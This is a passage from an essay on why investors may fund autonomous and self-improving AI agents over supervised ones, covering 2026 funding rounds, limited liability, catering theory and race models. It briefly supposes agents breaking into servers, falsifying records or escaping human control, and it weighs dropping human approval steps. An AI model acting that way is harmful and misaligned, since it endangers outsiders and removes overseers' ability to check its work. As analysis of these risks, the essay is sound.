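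The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the warnings in a tradition of marketing through "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used in the 1970s to denounce IBM's sales staff for frightening customers away from a competitor's machines. The comparison is loose, because AI companies warn people about their own technology. It fits better if their message is that the technology is dangerous and only a careful company should have it.

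In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. An outside assessment, Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The warning therefore had some basis, but it could also have been good publicity, because a bank that hears that a new model can break into its software has a reason to want the model for its own defence.

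The warnings are not working as advertising to the general public, if that is their purpose. Fast Company Middle East cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and it partly blames the way AI companies talk. Pew found that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Axios. These polls don't show whether the warnings impress corporate buyers and investors, a much smaller audience with different interests.

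Marketing is also a weak explanation for resignations. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Former employees may still own shares, but a public accusation like this would be an unlikely way to raise their price. Fortune (2026) compares the resignation with earlier departures, starting with Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023, and argues that those warnings got less response because there was no public backlash to build on.

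Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the suspicion more simply. People inside the labs see unreleased models and sincerely believe that AI could cure cancer or destroy humankind. When they describe the danger while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, outsiders hear either hypocrisy or marketing. If so, sincere and cynical executives would sound much the same, and their words alone are poor evidence of their motives.

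A share sale makes the tension harder to hide, because the company must describe the dangers in the same prospectus that invites people to invest. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mocked this problem with an imaginary prospectus offering "no guarantee" that the products would not cause the collapse of civilisation, a joke that depends on investors buying the shares despite the warning.

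## Do companies that promise these behaviours raise more money?

Funding rounds are better evidence than praise of what investors value, because praise costs them nothing. In 2026 several start-ups raised very large sums within months of launching by promising AI that improves itself. *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, counted more than $5 billion for such companies between January and mid-October. Three companies have since announced roughly $1.3 billion more, bringing the year's total to more than $6 billion.

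Huxiu calls the count incomplete, but it is also generous, because it includes companies that work on chip design, automated laboratories and AI that keeps learning after training. About half of the $5 billion went to three companies. One of them, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Its founder is David Silver, a core developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

### The 2026 rounds

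Five of the six companies below promise some form of self-improvement. The sixth, Cognition, sells autonomous coding agents. Recursive and Ricursive are separate companies.

| Company and month | Amount | Valuation | Age and staff | Product at the time | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence, January | $300 million | $4 billion | Launched under two months earlier | None at its seed round | Self-improving systems, starting with chip design |
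| Recursive Superintelligence, May | $650 million | $4.65 billion | About four months; fewer than 30 staff | None | AI that improves itself, starting with AI research |
| Mirendil, June | $200 million | $1 billion | Founders left Anthropic six months earlier | None | AI that does AI research, for outside users |
| Mirendil, November | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) | Launched five months earlier; "a small team" | Research tool in private beta | The same |
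| Cognition, September | Over $2 billion | $48 billion | Founded in 2023 | Devin, a coding agent | Software agents that handle whole projects |
| Noeri, November | $110 million | – | Newly launched | Software that proposes changes to a customer's AI systems | AI that improves as it learns a customer's business |
| Discovery Loop, December | $1.2 billion | – | Four months; 43 staff | Early results shared with a few companies | AI for machine learning, science and engineering |

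Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the deals. GV, which co-led Recursive's round, gave the amount and valuation. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported the company's age, staff and lack of a product. The age is less certain than the funding figures, because USVC's *Investing in Recursive*, a post by a fund that also invested in the round, dates the company's founding to a year before it.

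The figures for Ricursive come from its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), and the description of its aim comes from *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by its lead investor, Lightspeed. The company launched with a $35 million seed round at a $750 million valuation, according to *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design* (Hawley, 2026). Its valuation then rose more than fivefold, to $4 billion, in under two months.

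Mirendil's valuation rose fivefold in five months, to a reported $5 billion. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) gives the terms of the seed round. Mirendil (2026) announced in November that it had raised $1 billion but gave no valuation. The $5 billion figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

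Reports of Mirendil's talks at a $5 billion valuation appeared in September, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026), but the company published its first results only in the three weeks before the deal was announced in November. The results were respectable. One researcher working with agents had trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing. Investors may have seen some of this privately, but the public evidence came after the valuation was reported, so outsiders can't attribute the rise in valuation to demonstrated self-improvement.

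Discovery Loop's co-founder Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist at Google DeepMind, announced its seed round on 2 December. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) gives the amount, the staff and the investors, but no valuation. Huxiu wrote in October that the company was already seeking another round at $50 billion. That figure is an asking price and should carry little weight until investors agree to it.

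The companies in the table also mean very different things by "self-improvement", so a total of their funding combines safer and more dangerous designs. Noeri's software might suggest new instructions for an agent or a cheaper model for one step of a process. It explains each suggestion and sends it to a person for review, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*. This resembles ordinary software development because a person can still catch mistakes. When Mirendil trained its coding model, a researcher picked the ideas and judged the results, and agents ran the experiments, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Recursive wants its system to run the whole process.

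Huxiu reports that none of the start-ups has completed that loop. In October, Recursive still had no research results that outsiders could verify. But its chief executive, Richard Socher, says in Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the company's system has already outperformed "years of human optimization". Dean writes that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and is "starting to close the loop". The number of loops is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement each one produced.

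### What $155 million per employee means

Recursive had fewer than 30 employees, so its valuation came to more than $155 million per employee. That price cannot be based on sales, because there were none, or on the work that so few people could do by themselves. Investors were paying for the chance of something much larger. USVC concedes that the valuation "appears to be an extraordinary price" for a company with no public product, and says it based its investment mainly on what Recursive could become if its thesis is right.

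But the investors paid $650 million for about 14% of the company, which is around $22 million per employee rather than $155 million. Recursive has committed $410 million of that to a cloud computing contract with Amazon, which it calls the smallest such deal it will sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). The remaining $240 million comes to about $8 million per employee.

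Socher told TechCrunch that Recursive is "less about headcount and more about agent count". The company intends to replace researchers with computing, so its very high value per employee mostly reflects how far it expects to do that.

The size of a funding round is also misleading, because a company whose agents run experiments day and night needs more money than one that writes ordinary software. A large round may therefore reflect computing costs rather than investors' enthusiasm for self-improvement. Valuation is a better sign of enthusiasm, but only when compared with the valuation of a similar company that promises something else.

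### Money for safety

The natural comparison is with companies and researchers who try to make AI safer, but their funding is hard to total or to compare with venture investment. A grant, unlike a venture round, implies no valuation, and a funder may announce a budget years before researchers spend it. AI developers also pay their own safety teams out of general funds, so part of what investors give Anthropic or OpenAI pays for safety work but isn't counted in any safety total.

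Four sums for safety work come to just under $300 million together, less than half of Recursive's one round. Goodfire, which works on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Irregular, which tests models for dangerous hacking abilities and develops defences against them, announced $80 million in September 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, budgeted about $40 million for a call for technical safety research in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, partly in computing credits.

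Counting Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion as safety money would increase the total above about elevenfold. The laboratory, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when it raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, reportedly at a valuation of $32 billion. Whether to count it is debatable, because the company promises both to build a superintelligence and to make it safe, and investors may have paid mainly for the superintelligence. These sums are also examples rather than a complete list, and they cover different periods from Huxiu's count, so they can't support a precise ratio of safety money to self-improvement money.

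Investors also fund companies that promise predictable agents. Scaled Cognition raised $100 million in June 2026, at a reported valuation of $750 million, to build business AI that does not invent facts (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). That is a promise of reliability, which is not the same as safety. Noeri raised almost the same amount for AI that improves itself. Khosla Ventures, which led the Scaled Cognition round, also co-led Discovery Loop's. A venture firm invests in many companies, so it can back both reliability and self-improvement, and its portfolio is weak evidence of which it prefers.

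### Founders' reputations

The investors write at least as much about people as about technology when they explain their investments. USVC writes that its "investment thesis starts with founders" and calls Recursive's team the strongest concentration of AI research talent it has seen outside the leading laboratories. Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* discusses at length the careers of co-founders Josh Tobin and Jeff Clune. Amplify had also backed Tobin's previous company. Hamid (2026), in *Mirendil*, explains why the venture firm Kleiner Perkins invested in that company. The post directly endorses recursive self-improvement ("The loop is the product"), but much of it is about the founders' work at Google and Anthropic.

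Famous founders can raise similar sums with a very different promise. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, more than twice Recursive's. The company had not yet released a product. It had said that it wanted to build systems that work with people, rather than focus narrowly on fully autonomous AI.

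The reverse case, less famous founders promising self-improvement, is easier to find in China. Huxiu describes a start-up led by Chen Yongchao, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, that raised nearly 400 million yuan in two rounds within three months of its founding. That is under $60 million, less than a tenth of Recursive's round. The gap suggests that reputation matters a great deal, although Chinese start-ups raise money in a different market, where state-backed funds play a larger part. The sum is still large for a three-month-old company led by a young academic, so the promise may have helped too.

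Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has warned ever since that AI could escape human control, is perhaps the most surprising investor in any of these rounds. He is one of more than 200 individuals who invested in Discovery Loop, as is Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed such warnings. Dean does not disclose how much either invested, or why. Both have known Dean for years, and Hinton worked with him at Google, so it is reasonable to guess that they invested because they trust the founders. Hinton may also think that careful people should do this work if somebody is going to. His investment is not evidence that he considers self-improving AI safe, and Dean's announcement does not mention safety.

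### Revenue and ordinary business reasons

Cognition is the best case for an explanation based on sales. In May 2026 it raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion, and its *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $492 million. By September, run-rate revenue had grown to almost $900 million and the valuation had reached $48 billion, a figure confirmed by the company's lawyers, Latham & Watkins.

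| | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |

Investors paid 85% more for the company in September than in May, but almost exactly the same price for each dollar of sales. There is therefore no sign that they had come to value autonomy more. A multiple of 53 is still very high. It may include a premium for autonomy as well as an expectation of rapid growth, but the ratio can't separate the two.

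In the talks that followed, by contrast, Cognition has received offers at $70 billion to $80 billion, according to a Business Insider report summarised in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). That would be 78 to 89 times sales, based on September's revenue. But revenue had probably grown again by late October, and the terms could change. SpaceX had also agreed to buy Cognition's rival Cursor for $60 billion, which gave investors a new price for comparison.

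The younger companies have little or no revenue to explain their valuations, but some have a conventional business case. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* argues that designing an advanced chip takes one to three years and that human labour makes up roughly 50% to 70% of the cost. A 5-nanometre chip costs $450 million to $500 million to design, so labour would account for roughly $225 million to $350 million. A tool that saved a fifth of that labour would be worth buying even if it never improved itself.

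Mirendil's business case is more awkward from a safety point of view because it is the clearest example in these rounds of investors treating a limit on AI research as a gap in the market. In *Investing in Mirendil*, written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) argue that engineers outside the big laboratories need tools for advanced AI research, which the laboratories have little reason to sell to competitors. They mention that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research, along with requests related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for the block, and giving more scientists good research tools would have real benefits.

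### The general boom and selective reporting

Almost any AI company could raise money more easily in 2026 than a few years earlier. Some investors also had another reason to want more start-ups that need a lot of computing power. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in Recursive, Ricursive, Mirendil and Cognition, and its competitor AMD invested in Recursive. The Next Web suggests that the chipmakers see recursive self-improvement as a near-term source of customers. If so, they were partly paying for expected chip sales, and might have invested the same amount in a company that needed as much computing power for another purpose.

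Another explanation, from Huxiu, is that investors worry about diminishing returns from training ever larger models and want to buy into the next method early. It says they used to judge an AI company by the strength of its model and the number of its users, and now also ask whether its AI can speed up its own progress. In effect, Huxiu is claiming that a premium exists, but its evidence is investors' remarks and a list of large rounds. We would expect the same evidence if investors simply liked the founders and had learned to describe them in fashionable language.

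The list itself is another problem, because journalists write about the rounds that succeed. Suppose that 200 start-ups promise self-improvement, another 200 promise something more ordinary, and five in each group raise more than $500 million. An article about self-improvement will mention its five large rounds and none of the 195 companies that raised less or failed. Readers will infer that promising self-improvement attracts more money, even though both groups had the same number of large rounds. Companies also distort the picture by choosing what to disclose. Mirendil, for example, announced the size of its second round but not the valuation.

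### How to isolate a premium

A fair test would compare companies that differ in what they promise but are alike in everything else that affects the price. With enough companies, a researcher could estimate an equation such as

log(V) = a + b·S + c·F + d·R + e·T + error

where V is the valuation before the new money comes in, S is 1 if the company promises self-improvement and 0 if it doesn't, F measures the founders' records, R covers revenue and its growth, and T covers the date and stage of the round. The premium is b. If b were 0.3, a promise of self-improvement would go with a valuation about 35% higher, since e^0.3 is about 1.35. A second version could replace S with a score for how much autonomy the company promises its agents.

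A study of this question would need to include companies that tried to raise money and failed, and the people who classify the pitches should not know the valuations. It would also need well-known founders with ordinary pitches and unknown founders with ambitious ones. If only famous researchers promise recursive self-improvement, it is impossible to separate the promise's effect on the valuation from the effect of fame. The study would also need to record how much control people keep over each system, since otherwise Noeri and Recursive would fall into the same category.

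An experiment would address more of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign professional investors to read one of two descriptions of the same company, identical except for a paragraph saying whether its agents ask for approval. Any average difference in the price the investors offered would then come from that paragraph. But investors may answer differently when their own money is not at risk.

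The investors and reporters who explain these rounds make neither comparison, and outsiders would struggle to make the first one with public information. Large venture firms have the best data, because they keep the pitches they rejected as well as those they funded, but they have little reason to publish an estimate of how much they overpay for a fashionable promise.

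## Why might investors pay for riskier agents?

Nobody has measured a premium for autonomy or self-improvement, but there are good reasons to expect one. A company can sell an agent that works alone as a replacement for paid work, and employers spend far more on wages than on software. Investors also do not bear most of the harm the agent might do to other people. Both reasons would apply even if every investor were perfectly rational. A premium could also come from mistakes, if managers build whatever investors currently overvalue, or if investors hear more about what agents achieve than about what safeguards prevent.

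### Wages instead of software budgets

A company might spend $10,000 a year on QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 on an accountant to close its books. *Services*, an essay by the venture firm Sequoia, gives this example and advises founders to go after the larger sum. It puts spending on services at six times spending on software. Sequoia calls a product that helps a professional a copilot, and one that does the professional's work an autopilot.

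An accountant who uses a copilot takes responsibility for the result, whereas an autopilot's customer buys closed books. Suppose a customer's bookkeeping costs $120,000 in accountants' time. If a product does the work but an accountant still has to check it, which takes half the usual hours, the customer saves $60,000 and will not pay more than that for the product. If nobody has to check it, the customer could pay up to $120,000. An investor who values the seller on its future sales then has a reason to prefer the version without the check, even if the investor has no appetite for risk.

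Other investors make the same comparison with different numbers. Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* compares the $35 billion annual revenue of Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, with the $1.1 trillion that companies worldwide spend on sales and marketing salaries. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that companies spend about 10 times as much on salespeople as on software for them. He puts the ratio at 4 for support staff and as high as 25 for engineers. He thinks the opportunity is largest where the ratio is highest.

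Anthropic's figure is the largest of this kind. Before its listing, the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan (2026) discusses in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would earn if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, rather than what customers spend on software. The total is about half of what the world's workers earn, as estimated by Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training agents. Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of July was $65 billion, about 0.2% of the $30 trillion.

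A worker's wage is only the most that a seller could charge for an agent, though, and competition can push the price far below it. If several companies sell agents that close the books equally well, customers will pay roughly what the cheapest one charges. The newsletter writer Linas, in a critique of Sequoia's essay, says companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, replacing the $120,000 accountant would bring the seller $3,600, about a third of what the customer already pays for QuickBooks. Alex Brunicki, a venture investor whom Nolan interviewed, also expects specialised models built on cheap open-source systems to put pressure on prices.

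Customers won't pay close to a wage for an agent they keep having to rescue. When Mechanize introduced itself, it said that models could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails", and that such failings put most of the value of automated labour out of reach. Pricing agents against wages therefore rewards some kinds of safety. A customer who has replaced an accountant with an agent cares a great deal whether the books are right, but has much less reason to care whether the agent broke into someone else's server to finish them.

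### Losses that stop at the stake

Shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but they do not have to pay its debts. This rule, called limited liability, makes a share resemble an option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder gains when the price rises and loses only the fee when it falls. Similarly, if a company is worth *V* and owes *D* in damages, its shares are worth *V* − *D* or zero, whichever is greater. If a company worth $20 billion does $100 billion of damage, its shares become worthless and its victims bear the remaining $80 billion of losses.

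An invented example shows how this can affect investors' choice between two agents. The investors have $1 billion to put into one of them. The supervised agent has a 20% chance of being worth $10 billion. The autonomous agent has a 15% chance of being worth $20 billion and, independently, a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of harm to other people.

| Billions of dollars | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent |
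|---|---|---|
| Expected value to investors | 20% × 10 = 2 | 15% × 20 = 3 |
| Stake | 1 | 1 |
| **Investors' expected net gain** | **1** | **2** |
| Expected harm to others | 0 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
| **Society's expected net gain** | **1** | **0** |

The investors choose the autonomous agent, although society as a whole would do better with the supervised one. The autonomous agent is more likely to fail commercially, but the investors bear that risk themselves, and the larger potential profit more than compensates them. Their choice is worse for society only because they don't account for the harm to others.

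The law could make investors take the harm into account by holding the company liable for it. Investors expect to gain $1 billion more from the autonomous agent than from the supervised one, so they would prefer supervision if the expected liability exceeded $1 billion. Since the accident has a 2% chance of happening, the company would have to pay more than $50 billion, or half the actual harm, if it happened. If the company had to pay the full $100 billion, the expected liability would be $2 billion, and investors' expected gain from the autonomous agent would fall to zero, the same as society's.

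But a court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Suppose the company has spent its $1 billion on development and owns nothing except its agent. When the accident happens, there is an 85% chance that the agent has failed commercially and the company is worth nothing, and a 15% chance that the company is worth $20 billion. The victims can therefore collect $3 billion on average. Since the chance of an accident is 2%, the company's expected payment is only $0.06 billion, even if the court orders it to pay for all the harm. The investors still expect to gain $1.94 billion, so they choose the autonomous agent.

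If the company also owns *A* billion dollars of cash or property, with *A* no higher than 80, its expected payment rises to 0.02 × (*A* + 3) billion dollars. This reaches $1 billion when *A* is 47.

| Other assets ($ billions) | Expected payment to victims | Owners' expected net gain from the autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.74 |
| 47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

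Anthropic could pay for an accident of this size because it has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but Recursive could not, with roughly $240 million left after its Amazon contract. The same liability law should therefore restrain the largest developers much more than a start-up, even though the start-up's agent may be just as dangerous. Insurance could cover the damages a start-up can't pay, but insurers are retreating from AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

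It is also unclear how much liability even a rich developer would face. The Trump administration supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models. If criminal penalties applied to individual managers, they could solve part of the problem of empty companies, because managers can be imprisoned even when their company is bankrupt.

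*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a version of this argument to agents by comparing the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while verification takes human time and experience. The paper uses this difference to explain why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company that uses unverified agents for such work keeps the savings while the risk spreads to everyone else, so skipping verification can be rational for each company even though it harms them collectively.

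This is a theory, and its conclusion depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can't safely take over verification, because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may have the same blind spots. That seems too pessimistic for at least some cases. OpenAI estimates that an automated monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, and such monitoring costs far less than having a person read every step.

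### Managers who supply what investors overvalue

Limited liability can distort a company's choices even when investors value it correctly. If they overvalue it, its managers may have another reason to build the wrong thing. *A Catering Theory of Dividends* (Baker and Wurgler, 2002) developed this idea to explain why companies start or stop paying dividends, which are cash payments to shareholders. In a perfectly efficient market, paying a dividend would not change a company's value, because shareholders who wanted cash could sell a few shares instead.

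Catering needs investors whose liking for some type of share comes and goes for reasons unrelated to its true value. It also needs limits on the professional traders who would otherwise bet against the mispricing and remove it. Finally, managers must be willing to supply what investors want. In Baker and Wurgler's model, a manager pays a dividend if

*P*₁ − *P*₀ ≥ *k* × *λ* / (1 − *λ*)

where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are today's share prices with and without the dividend, *k* is the long-run cost of paying it, and *λ* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the manager gives to the long run. A manager who weighs the present and the long run equally will pay only if the rise in price covers the cost. A manager with a *λ* of 0.2 will pay even if the rise is just a quarter of the cost.

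The same formula could describe a developer deciding whether to remove an approval step. If investors add $300 million to the valuation of a company whose agents run unattended, a manager with a *λ* of 0.2 would accept up to $1.2 billion of long-run damage to the company to get that increase. Damage to outsiders would not count, so catering can add to the problem of limited liability.

Baker and Wurgler suggest that investors sort shares by simple labels such as "tech stocks" or "utilities". "Dividend payer" is another such label, and it applies whether a company pays a little or a lot. When the shares of dividend payers had been relatively expensive, more companies started paying dividends, and this relative price alone explained 60% of the yearly variation in the rate at which companies started paying. "Self-improving" could work as a similar label, since Noeri and Recursive use it for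 very different amounts of human control. This would make catering less dangerous in some cases, because a manager who can collect the premium by changing the marketing doesn't need to change the agent.

A dividend is a financial decision, however, and building an agent is more like building a factory. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, tested whether catering also affects what companies build. They assume that some shareholders will sell before the market corrects its mistake, so managers who serve those shareholders care about the mistaken price. In their model, managers keep investing until the last dollar they spend adds only 1/*γ* dollars of true value, where

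*γ* = 1 + *αq* / (*q* + *p*)

Here *α* is the proportion by which the market overprices the company, *q* is how quickly shareholders sell, and *p* is how quickly the overpricing fades. If a company is 50% overpriced and *q* equals *p*, then *γ* is 1.25, and managers will keep investing until another dollar of investment creates only 80 cents of value.

Nobody can observe overpricing directly, so Polk and Sapienza used discretionary accruals as a proxy. This accounting measure is the amount by which a company's reported profits exceed the cash it takes in, beyond what is normal for that company. A company can raise it by, for example, booking sales before customers have paid. Earlier research had found that the shares of companies with high discretionary accruals later did badly, which suggests investors had paid too much for them.

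They then compared this measure with spending on buildings and equipment, using more than 31,000 yearly records of American companies between 1963 and 2000. They adjusted for cash flow, investment opportunities, the year and lasting differences between companies. When discretionary accruals were one standard deviation higher, a company invested an extra 2% of its capital, or about 7% more than average. The difference was still about 5% among companies that had sold no new shares, so the ease with which overpriced companies can raise money by selling shares does not fully explain it.

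The link was about twice as strong in companies that spent heavily on research and development, which are harder to value, and about 50% stronger in companies whose shares changed hands quickly. Companies that invested unusually heavily also had lower returns later. The top fifth returned about 0.45 percentage points a month less than the bottom fifth, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. This makes it less likely that the companies investing heavily had simply spotted better opportunities than others.

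Polk and Sapienza admit that their evidence cannot be conclusive, because their measure might reflect differences in risk that investors price correctly. Their most direct test, whether companies overinvest more in years when investors pay more for companies that invest heavily, gave only a weak result. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny's older *Stock Market and Investment* also offers evidence on the other side: companies did not sharply raise their investment during the share boom of the late 1920s, or slash it after the crash of 1987.

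AI developers resemble the companies where catering was strongest, because they spend heavily on research and are very hard to value. But most of them are still private, so their investors can't easily sell at short notice, which should make managers more patient. The effect of 2% of capital was on how much companies built, not on whether they chose dangerous designs. We can reasonably expect some catering in AI, but the theory applies to autonomy only if investors overvalue it, and the funding rounds of 2026 don't show whether they do.

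### Stories and single numbers

Investors may overvalue autonomy because of the stories they hear. The economist Robert Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, argues that simple stories can affect how much people spend and invest. He describes how they spread with a model that epidemiologists have used since 1927. It divides a population into people who have not caught the story (*S*), people who are spreading it (*I*), and people who have lost interest (*R*):

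d*S*/d*t* = −*cSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *rI*

d*R*/d*t* = *rI*

The story spreads when someone telling it meets someone who hasn't heard it, at a rate set by *c*, and tellers lose interest at the rate *r*. How many people it eventually reaches depends on the ratio of *c* to *r*. In Shiller's illustration, one of 100 people starts telling the story, with *c* at 0.005 and *r* at 0.05, and it reaches almost everyone. If *c* is a tenth as large, the same equations imply that it reaches only about 14 people. A story that is somewhat less fun to repeat can therefore reach far fewer people, even if it is just as true.

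Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, a diagram of the idea that cutting very high taxes can raise tax revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a napkin at a restaurant dinner in 1974. Hardly anyone talked about it until 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the story. Wanniski gave no data showing that American taxes were high enough for the argument to apply, and Laffer later said he could not remember the event. The idea became famous anyway and helped justify large tax cuts.

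Agents have produced stories that are easy to retell, like the one about Diamandis's agent doing eight hours of work while he slept. Evidence that a safeguard works is much harder to retell. "The agent did not break any rules in 80 test runs" is not a story, and to interpret it a listener needs to know how hard the tests were and how often other agents failed them. Capability numbers are easier to repeat, as Sequoia's use of METR's time horizon shows.

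The $30 trillion market size is another such number. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat it as something like a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products, while small investors were more likely to take it at face value. If he is right, simple numbers matter less in private funding rounds than after a listing. But irrelevant news can sway professional investors too. Shiller and two colleagues surveyed institutional investors and wealthy Americans, who thought a stock market crash more likely if an earthquake had recently struck within 30 miles of them.

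Stories about danger can spread just as well as stories about success. Summer Yue's race to save her inbox made a better story than most product launches, and the Hugging Face breach got far more attention than any safety test that went smoothly. So the bias is towards things that happened, whether good or bad. Investors may pay too little for a safeguard while it is working, and more than the evidence warrants after a dramatic failure.

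The evidence that narratives cause investment decisions is weaker than the evidence for catering. Shiller says he knows of no controlled experiment showing that stories drive economic ups and downs, and that the ups and downs might instead drive the stories. A rising valuation, for example, gives people something to talk about. The Cato Institute's *Narrative Economics*, a review of his later book on the subject, adds that nobody really knows why some stories spread and others don't. This makes it very hard to predict a boom from stories, even though it is easy to explain one with them afterwards.

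### Useful autonomy and diversified owners

Investors may also pay for autonomy because it is useful. A company that uses an agent to close its books for a fraction of the usual cost benefits, and so do its customers if it passes on the savings. A higher valuation for the agent's developer may then be a fair forecast of the value the agent will create. Cognition's valuation, which rose in step with its sales, fits this explanation better than the others.

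This benefit could reverse the conclusion of the invented example, which counted only the investors and the people the agent might harm. Suppose that for every dollar an agent is worth to its investors, customers gain *b* dollars more than they pay. Society's expected gain is then 1 + 2*b* billion dollars from the supervised agent and 3*b* billion from the autonomous one. If *b* is greater than 1, the autonomous agent is better for society too, even with a 2% chance of a $100 billion accident. Successful technologies can easily give customers that much, so a premium alone doesn't show that investors are backing the wrong agents. Still, a developer that could prevent the accident for less than $2 billion should do so whatever *b* is, and investors who don't pay for the harm have no reason to insist on it.

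Some investors may pay for supervision because they also own shares in the companies an agent could harm. A pension fund might own 1% of the AI company and 1% of every other large company, so it loses money if an agent shuts down a bank or ruins a manufacturer's data. Suppose autonomy adds $1 billion to the AI company's profit and causes $2 billion in expected harm. The fund's share of the extra profit is $10 million. If all the harm fell on companies it owns, its expected loss would be $20 million. The fund therefore does better with the supervised agent if more than half of the harm falls on those companies, even without any liability law.

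Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will hold something close to an index of the big AI companies rather than bet on one winner. Such an investor gains little when one developer cuts corners to take customers from another, because it owns shares in both.

The argument is much weaker for the investors who set prices in the early rounds. A venture firm that owns 10% of a start-up, and no shares in the companies its agent might damage, gets a share of the profit but bears none of the harm. The pension funds that supply the firm's money may be diversified, but they don't choose the start-ups or sit on their boards. Even after a start-up goes public, diversified shareholders may have little say. Mowshowitz, for example, expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of shares.

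Much of the possible harm would also fall outside any portfolio, for example on patients whose records an agent falsifies or on public services that stop working after an attack. A pension fund's members may be among the people harmed, but its managers normally have a duty to protect their savings, and the fund's accounts wouldn't record any other harm to them.

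## Does competition leave safety underfunded, and what could correct it?

The investors in the invented example chose between a supervised agent and an autonomous one without worrying about competitors. A developer with rivals has a further reason to neglect safety, because it could use the time and money that safety work takes to release its product sooner. But competition can also improve safety if customers avoid products that cause them trouble. Researchers have modelled both effects.

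### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

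Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

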